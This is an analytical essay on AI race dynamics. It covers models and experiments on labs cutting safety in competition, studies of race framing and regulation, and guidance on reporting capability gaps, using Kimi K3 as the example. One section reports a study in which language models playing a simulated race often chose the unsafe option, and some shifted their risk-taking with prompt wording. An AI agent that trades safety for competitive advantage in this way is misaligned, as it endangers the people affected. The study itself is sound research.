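Developers could also share their discoveries, which would reveal more than their rank in the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to outperforming top human experts in every field. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common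 rule that limits research at every lab would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 4%.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not predictions of the model. The model is more useful for comparing causes. The contest for the prize explains about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance of catastrophe from racing is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 44%. The rest comes from danger that each lab creates but does not bear.

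Gan calculates that if every lab published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. An open-weight release such as Kimi K3 falls far short of this, because it gives rivals a finished model instead of each discovery as the developer makes it.

In the model, a lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down less than it does. The model also predicts little effect on speed from the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026, because the accord leaves each company free to go as fast as it likes. The accord does provide for safety audits, which could reduce risk.

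### The experiment with 338 players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited volunteers online and put them in pairs, and the two people in each pair played companies competing to develop a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

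In every round, both players chose between a safe move, which took them forward 1 step, and an unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5 steps and earned more points in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

Only the winner of a race risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The risk was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who made unsafe moves half the time in the 60% group had a 30% risk.

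The table shows a player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules.

| Player's moves | Rival's moves | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safe | All safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe, the rest safe | All safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| All unsafe | All safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| All unsafe | All unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| All safe | All unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

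With a 10% cap, always being unsafe is a good strategy whatever the rival does. With a 90% cap, it is a terrible strategy, but a single unsafe move against a careful rival still raises the expected score from 59 to 99. The game gives the whole prize to a player who is only half a step ahead, so it creates strong race pressure even when unsafe moves are very risky.

#### The planned tests

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their hypotheses publicly before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe moves. But players chose the unsafe move 56% of the time under both caps, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

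Players paid some attention to danger. The researchers later added the group with a 10% cap, and its members chose the unsafe move 64% of the time. The difference from each of the other groups is only just statistically significant.

#### Replies to a rival's unsafe move

The more interesting results come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. Such analyses are good for finding ideas, but their results are more likely to be due to chance.

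Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their rival had just done so. In the most detailed analysis, among players who had themselves just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one (a coefficient of about 0.6). For example, a 50% chance of an unsafe move would rise to about 65%.

The size of the effect depends on the statistical model. The estimate is 2.3 to 2.4 times the odds in simpler models, but only about 1.3 times in the model the researchers registered in advance, which narrowly misses statistical significance. That model lets each pair have its own usual level of unsafe play, which may absorb part of the effect if two players drew each other into taking risks. The effect has the same direction in every model, so the finding is plausible, but 1.8 is not a precise measurement.

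Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these associations do not prove that one move caused the next, because each move depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

#### The effect of falling behind

The study's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development, but the statistics only partly support this. In the most detailed model, the effect of being behind depends on what both players did in the previous round. The table shows the effect of being one step further behind, calculated from the published coefficients.

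| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Change in the odds of an unsafe move |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | +34% |
| Safe | Unsafe | +8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | −16% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −19% |

Players who had just played safe tended to take more risks when they fell behind, while those who had just taken a risk tended to take fewer. The 34% figure is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the model leaves out each player's first move. In a simpler model that doesn't combine position with previous move, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to take risks, but this effect is not significant.

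The effect of a player's position is hard to separate from the player's habits, partly because unsafe moves are faster, so people who like taking risks tend to be ahead. Winners chose the unsafe move 16 percentage points more often than losers. To isolate the effect of position, researchers would have to assign positions at random, for example by giving some players a head start.

The researchers also compared the results with an evolutionary model, in which simulated players gradually copy more successful strategies. With its standard settings, the model predicts unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time under the three caps. Real players' rates were very different. The model fits better with a lot of randomness added, so the better fit is weak evidence that people followed the model's strategies.

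### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the race with language models as players. Fernández Domingos and Han were co-authors. The table shows how often six of the seven models in the main comparison chose the unsafe move in the first five rounds, and what best predicted their later moves.

| Player | Unsafe moves | Best predictor of the next move |
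|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Risk cap |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stood out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Risk cap |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Risk cap |

GPT-5.4-nano and the human players had almost the same average but played quite differently. Claude Opus 5 took the unsafe option in nearly every decision under the 10% cap and almost never under the 90% cap, whereas people changed their behaviour much less. Most of the models stuck to a few patterns of play, while human players showed all 11 patterns the researchers identified.

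Falling behind did not affect language models any more consistently than it affected people. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. After the researchers told it to act as an executive comfortable with high risk, it chose the unsafe move less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe move about 85% of the time in every position unless it was given such instructions.

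It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers' main test of understanding covered only Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not in the table. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. When the researchers told it the consequences of each move for the current round, its share of unsafe moves rose from 52% to 61%, even though the rules were the same. Pham and colleagues therefore describe their results as exploratory and limited to the models and prompts they tested.

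The results matter for companies that let AI agents make decisions in a competitive setting, though they are not a substitute for evidence about people. Changing a sentence or two in an agent's instructions could affect its caution more than its position in the race does.

### Race framing and support for regulation

Talk about a rival can make people feel race pressure even if they know little about its models. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the risks of this kind of rhetoric. Fernández Domingos and Han cite the paper among works arguing that talk of a race may undermine cooperation on responsible AI development.

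*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies in the United States and China use the idea of a race as a reason not to regulate AI. Its examples, such as a statement by Senator Ted Cruz, show that politicians use the argument, but not that it changes anyone's mind.

In a direct test, researchers would tell some randomly chosen people that a rival country is close behind in AI, tell others nothing, and then ask both groups about safety rules. No published experiment appears to have measured support for AI regulation this way.

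The nearest test is a survey experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019). Some Americans read a short article urging the country to stay ahead of China. Others read an article that quoted either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking and warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards.

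The article about staying ahead made little difference to either answer. Only the warning that quoted Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. But everyone in the survey, including people who read no article, was first told that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding a nationalist message after people had heard about a race, but could not show the effect of hearing about the race.

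Other experiments cover parts of the question:

- Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that Americans supported AI regulation less after reading about AI's environmental benefits. Framing can therefore change support for regulation, though this message had nothing to do with rivals.
- In *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, reminders of the two countries' technology conflict made Chinese internet users more willing to share personal data with private companies. People gave up some protection when they thought about a rival, but the protection was privacy, not the safety of AI models.
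- Cheng (2026) found that messages about a technological threat to the nation made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system.
- *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an informal test in which about half of 42 people imagined a Chinese AI breakthrough before estimating the chances of cooperation between the United States and China. A group of that size is too small to settle much.

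Opinion polls suggest that the race argument has limits. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most American voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Respondents had to choose between the two, so the survey measures which they value more, but it doesn't show how many would have supported the rules if nobody had mentioned China. Politicians may respond to the argument more than voters do, and none of these studies tested them.

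### From games to companies and states

Players in both the human and the language-model races saw everyone's true position after every round, so the experiments did not test misperception. They can suggest how someone who really is behind might act, but not how someone acts after a misleading benchmark or headline. Researchers could test this by adding random errors to the rival's position that some players see, or by letting the rival choose which of its results to reveal. If false reports of a close rival led to more unsafe moves, that would be direct evidence for the danger that the 2013 model only implies.

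The strongest result in the human experiment concerns a rival's conduct rather than its capability. If companies behave similarly, news that a competitor has skipped a safeguard could do more harm than news that it has caught up. The release of Kimi K3 involved both, since the model scored well and had weak safeguards. Companies usually know less about each other's precautions than the players did, and a company that assumes the worst about a rival could start a cycle of carelessness even if the rival had taken no shortcuts.

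The games also limited the harm from a setback to the winner, who lost everything, whereas a serious AI disaster would hurt rivals and the public too. It is hard to say how spreading the harm more widely would change behaviour. Some players might have been more careful if their choices could hurt other people, and others less careful because they would not bear all the harm themselves.

The players also decided alone, within two minutes and for a few pounds. In a company, safety staff, lawyers and the risk to its reputation can restrain a hasty executive, but an executive can also override them, as the accounts of GPT-4o's launch suggest. The experiment resembles government decisions even less, because a minister does not choose how carefully to test a model but can change the rules of the race for everyone.

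Race pressure depends heavily on how much a developer gains from a small lead. In the experiment, half a step was enough to win all 100 points. Ordinary competition between AI companies is milder, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all earn large revenues at the same time, and the company in second place this month may lead the next. A single rival release should therefore create less pressure than in the experiment. But some executives and officials believe that the first developer to build AI that can improve itself will gain a permanent advantage. Someone who believes this faces incentives much closer to those in the experiment, and has more reason to cut a test short when a rival appears to be half a step ahead.

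## How analysts can report a capability gap accurately

Accurate reports can give readers different impressions of the same capability gap. On July 20, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that the model had narrowed China's gap with the United States to "a matter of weeks", based on Ryan Fedasiuk's reading of general rankings. Four days later, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), by the same reporter, described the model as far behind American models, based on the two governments' hacking tests. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have worked for decades on how to report uncertain findings, and psychologists have tested some of their methods.

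### Words and numbers

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". The CIA's Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65/35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

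Kent proposed five bands of probability, each with its own phrase. He also wanted analysts to use "possible" only when they could not estimate the odds, and never to strengthen it with words like "serious". Other organisations, including the US intelligence agencies and the IPCC (the United Nations body that assesses climate science), later adopted similar scales, but these scales do not agree with one another.

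| Term | Kent | US intelligence agencies | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very (or highly) likely | 87–99% | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought that fixed definitions gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Studies partly support the second objection. A survey that Wark reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other terms. In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from IPCC reports on people in 24 countries. Readers took the probability terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

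Analysts can make a word like "likely" clearer by putting a numeric range beside it. In an experiment published in 2019 by Bonnie Wintle and colleagues, 924 people interpreted the probability terms that US intelligence agencies use. Their interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time when they saw only the words, and 66% of the time when the range followed in brackets. Definitions that readers had to open in a separate window made little difference. Writing "likely (55–80%)" in the sentence itself is therefore better than defining the term in a glossary at the back of a report.

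The precision of a numerical forecast can also be informative. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts about world politics and found that rounding them to a few verbal categories made them less accurate.

### Likelihood and confidence

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also known as ICD 203, sets the rules for American intelligence analysts. It separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning are. For example, someone can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

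The IPCC first rates its confidence in a finding by the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees, then adds a likelihood where the evidence supports one. This approach is useful for AI benchmarks because ten tests that a developer chose and ran itself are limited evidence, even if their results agree.

ODNI also requires analysts to describe their sources' motives and possible biases, separate information from assumptions, and explain any change from an earlier judgement. It tells them not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. These rules followed the failed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which gave confidence levels without explaining them. Congress later required regular reviews of how agencies express uncertainty. The experiments show that clearer wording helps readers understand an estimate, but following every rule does not guarantee that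 the estimate is correct.

### What to include about a new model

Kent used a photographed airfield to distinguish three kinds of statement. The length of its runway is a fact. Calling it a military airfield is a judgement based on good but indirect evidence. Whether its owners will lengthen the runway may be unknowable, because they may not have decided. Similarly, a model's score on a named test is a fact, its lag in months is a judgement, and whether its developer will overtake the leader may be unknowable.

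A report on a new model should:

1. name the tests, who ran them and which models they compared;
2. give the gap in months as a range for each subject, and say what the model can do in absolute terms;
3. treat claims about cost, chips and copying separately from test scores;
4. say what outsiders do not yet know, and when they may find out;
5. say which results would change the estimate;
6. say which decision the finding affects, if any.

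The first item matters because a new version of an index can change the gap even when the models stay the same. On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, with 60% of the weight on tests that have private questions or withheld answers. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models was three points on the old version and 12 on the new one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released four days earlier, was the best open-weight model on both. An analyst who compared the two figures would have reported a sudden Chinese setback. To measure a real change, the analyst must score the older models on the new tests too.

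Points are also hard to interpret without a time scale. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) described the same model as 93 days behind on one index and 11 to 12 points behind on another. Few readers could tell whether those figures agreed. The title of Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI is a better example because it names the group of models, the subject and a range of months. UK AISI went further in July by setting its new estimate of the hacking gap beside its earlier one. The Kimi K3 assessment by UK AISI and CAISI lists an August 12 update without describing what changed.

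A model's absolute ability matters most to people defending a network. Kimi K3 trailed the leaders but could still sometimes complete UK AISI's simulated company attack. Once leading models finish a test nearly every time, it no longer shows how far ahead they are, so UK AISI built harder simulations. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that those two models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A model that matched all three on the old test could still be far behind the two Astra models.

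Claims about cost need as much care as claims about scores. On July 17, 老编聊科技 (2026) said in the headline of *Kimi K3实测*, an article on the Chinese site 凤凰网, that Kimi K3 nearly matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 at a third of the cost. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in *Kimi K3* that the model cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of office tasks and took almost an hour per task. These findings do not directly contradict each other, because they compare Kimi K3 with different American models. But a task can be expensive even when the price per token is low. If a model costs a third as much per token but uses four times as many tokens, the task costs a third more.

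### A statement about Kimi K3

#### Release day

By the end of Kimi K3's first day, an analyst could have had these figures, all of which 老编聊科技 reported.

| Test | Source of the score | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (programming tasks) | Moonshot | 88.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8, Fable 5 84.6 |
| SWE Marathon (long programming tasks) | Moonshot | 42.0 | Opus 4.8 40.0, Fable 5 35.0 |
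| Web-page code | Arena | 1,679 | Fable 5 1,631, GPT-5.6 Sol 1,618 |
| General index | Artificial Analysis | 57 | Close to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 |

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the model consistently beat every model tested except Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If Moonshot was right, the release dates of GPT-5.5 (April) and Fable 5 (June) suggest that American developers had reached Kimi K3's level one to three months earlier. Open-weight models had previously been about four months further behind on private tests than on public ones, so a careful analyst would have raised the upper estimate from three months to seven. The probabilities below are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably have chosen slightly different ones.

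> In general programming and office work, Kimi K3 is very likely (80–95%) one to seven months behind the best American models. Moonshot ranks it below two of them overall, though Arena's users prefer its web pages to those of both. Nobody has published a hacking result for it, but judging by earlier Chinese models, the gap there is likely (55–80%) three to nine months. Confidence in both estimates is low, because Moonshot chose most of the tests and outsiders cannot yet download the model. The scores do not show which chips Moonshot used or whether it trained on rivals' answers. Moonshot has promised the weights and a technical report by July 27. A hacking score equal to GPT-5.5's would put the hacking gap at about three months, and a score below Claude Opus 4.6's would put it above five. Organisations should consider speeding up their security updates, because anyone with suitable computers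 will soon be able to run this model. Its release does not change how dangerous any American model is, or how much testing that model needs.

The first range includes both Zvi Mowshowitz's guess of six months and Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks". That makes it hard to use in a headline, but the evidence available on July 16 was not enough to choose between the two estimates. An outlet with room for one sentence could have said that Kimi K3 led one ranking for web-page code and, by its developer's own account, trailed two American models overall.

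#### After the first independent tests

The next week's results moved the estimates in different directions. On July 21, Artificial Analysis published scores from AA-Briefcase, a private test in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar work from thousands of files. Kimi K3 scored 1,543, behind Fable 5 (1,574) but ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (1,501) and Opus 4.8 (1,347). On the usual scale for such ratings, Fable 5's 31-point lead means it would win about 54% of comparisons with Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been out for only five or six weeks when Kimi K3 appeared, so Fedasiuk's phrase fairly described the gap on this kind of work. The hacking tests two days later showed a gap of roughly three to five months.

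> This assessment was revised on July 24. In office work, the gap is likely (55–80%) one to three months. The earlier upper limit of seven months allowed for a poor result on private tests, but Kimi K3 has now done well on one. In hacking, the gap is likely (55–80%) three to six months. That range is narrower than before because two governments have tested the model, which completed an attack on a simulated, weakly defended network once in ten attempts. Confidence is moderate for office work, where the estimate rests mainly on one firm's tests, and low to moderate for hacking, where the governments ran only a few tests. The programming estimate is unchanged because there are no new independent results. On office tasks, the model costs more to run than Opus 4.8. Its chips and training data remain unknown. The weights and technical report should allow broader tests after July 27.

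This revision did not fully support either side of the July argument. Shen's second article presented Kimi K3's result on one test of building attacks as an "overall score". Without the name of the test, readers could easily have mistaken that result for a correction of the first article, though it covered a different subject.

### Expecting too little progress

An analyst who has seen several false alarms may start to treat every strong release as another. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress.

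| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
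| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd traces some of his errors to how he read test scores. On the steady trends he describes, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, though it looks trivial. He also set many forecasts halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, but progress continued at the faster rate.

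The record does not support doubling every forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, one of the most aggressive available, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far.

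These forecasts concern AI in general, but they help explain reactions to rivals. Someone who expects too little progress from everyone will be surprised by each Chinese release, even when the gap stays the same. They may conclude that China is catching up when both countries are moving faster than expected. An analyst can guard against this by checking how much the leaders improved over the same months.

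#### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and many users were disappointed. A fault in the system that chose between model versions made it seem less capable on its first day, and OpenAI had withdrawn older models that people liked. Gary Marcus called GPT-5 overhyped. In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked whether AI might not get much better. David Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong.

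When GPT-5 was released, people who disputed that AI progress had slowed had better evidence than those who claimed it had. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, put GPT-5 at two hours and 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3, released in April. That rise fitted METR's long-run trend, in which the length doubled about every seven months. Newport reasonably argued that making models larger was bringing smaller gains than before. But users' disappointment mostly showed that GPT-5 had fallen short of their expectations, and was poor evidence that progress had slowed.

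#### Habitual reassurance

An analyst who always says that a rival remains far behind can seem to have good judgement for a long time. If one release in five sharply narrows the gap, an analyst who gives that outcome a 1% chance every time will still seem right after four releases out of five.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster states and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The reassuring analyst averages 0.20, an analyst who says 20% every time averages 0.16, and an alarmist who says 90% every time averages 0.65. The alarmist does worst in this example, but the score doesn't measure how much harm each error does, and a single missed advance could matter more than several false alarms.

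Analysts also risk overcorrecting. In 1976, after complaints that it underestimated Soviet forces, the CIA let a panel of outside critics, later known as Team B, write a separate assessment of Soviet strategy. The panel said the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. Its defenders say it was right about Soviet nuclear strategy. But its members were known for taking an alarming view of the Soviet Union, so the exercise replaced one possible bias with another. Checking the CIA's past estimates against what happened would have been a better way to find out whether they were too low.

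### Speakers' incentives

People who comment on a new model often benefit from a particular conclusion about the capability gap. A developer that trails the leaders benefits from seeming level with them, especially when it needs customers or investors. A leading developer may want customers to think its lead is large and lawmakers to think it is small. Nvidia benefits from optimism about chip demand and from looser export controls. Officials may prefer to describe the gap as wide or narrow, depending on which policy they are defending. Investors gain from alarm if they have bet against a company's shares, and from calm if they own them.

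An analyst should give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. Moonshot's admission that Kimi K3 trailed two American models is more convincing than the model's first place on tests Moonshot selected. But a motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false. AI company leaders had the most obvious reasons to exaggerate, yet Todd found that they were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. Superforecasters, who had much less at stake, made worse predictions.

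Asking for evidence that someone else can check is usually more productive. Officials could have done this with Anthropic's claims about the Fable 5 jailbreak in June.

### When accurate news adds to race pressure

Accurate reporting could make a race more dangerous, because a leader that learns a rival is close may cut its safety work, as in the 2013 model of competing teams. On this view, an agency that measures a narrow gap should not report it.

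However, people usually hear about a released model even if analysts say nothing. Moonshot published its own scores and Arena published a ranking within hours. If careful testers had stayed silent, companies and officials would have relied on those figures alone. Careful reports can also ease the pressure. The hacking results for Kimi K3, for example, should have eased it for anyone who thought America had lost its lead in everything.

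Precise wording may help too. In survey experiments published in 2017, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser found that when national security professionals received probabilities as numbers, they were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information first. The experiments did not concern AI. When participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate.

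An agency could publish a larger gap than it measured, hoping to calm people. This would work only until outsiders tested the model. Companies and officials would then have good reason to ignore the agency's next reassurance, even if it was true.

The objection is stronger when the finding is secret. Suppose a government learns that an unreleased Chinese model matches the best American one. Announcing this could set off a rush and expose the government's source. Officials could reasonably tell only the people who need to prepare defences, and set a date to reconsider. But long secrecy makes an agreement to slow down harder to sustain, because nobody can see whether others are keeping to it. Officials should decide whom to tell only after the analysts have settled the estimate, so that fear of the public's reaction does not change it.
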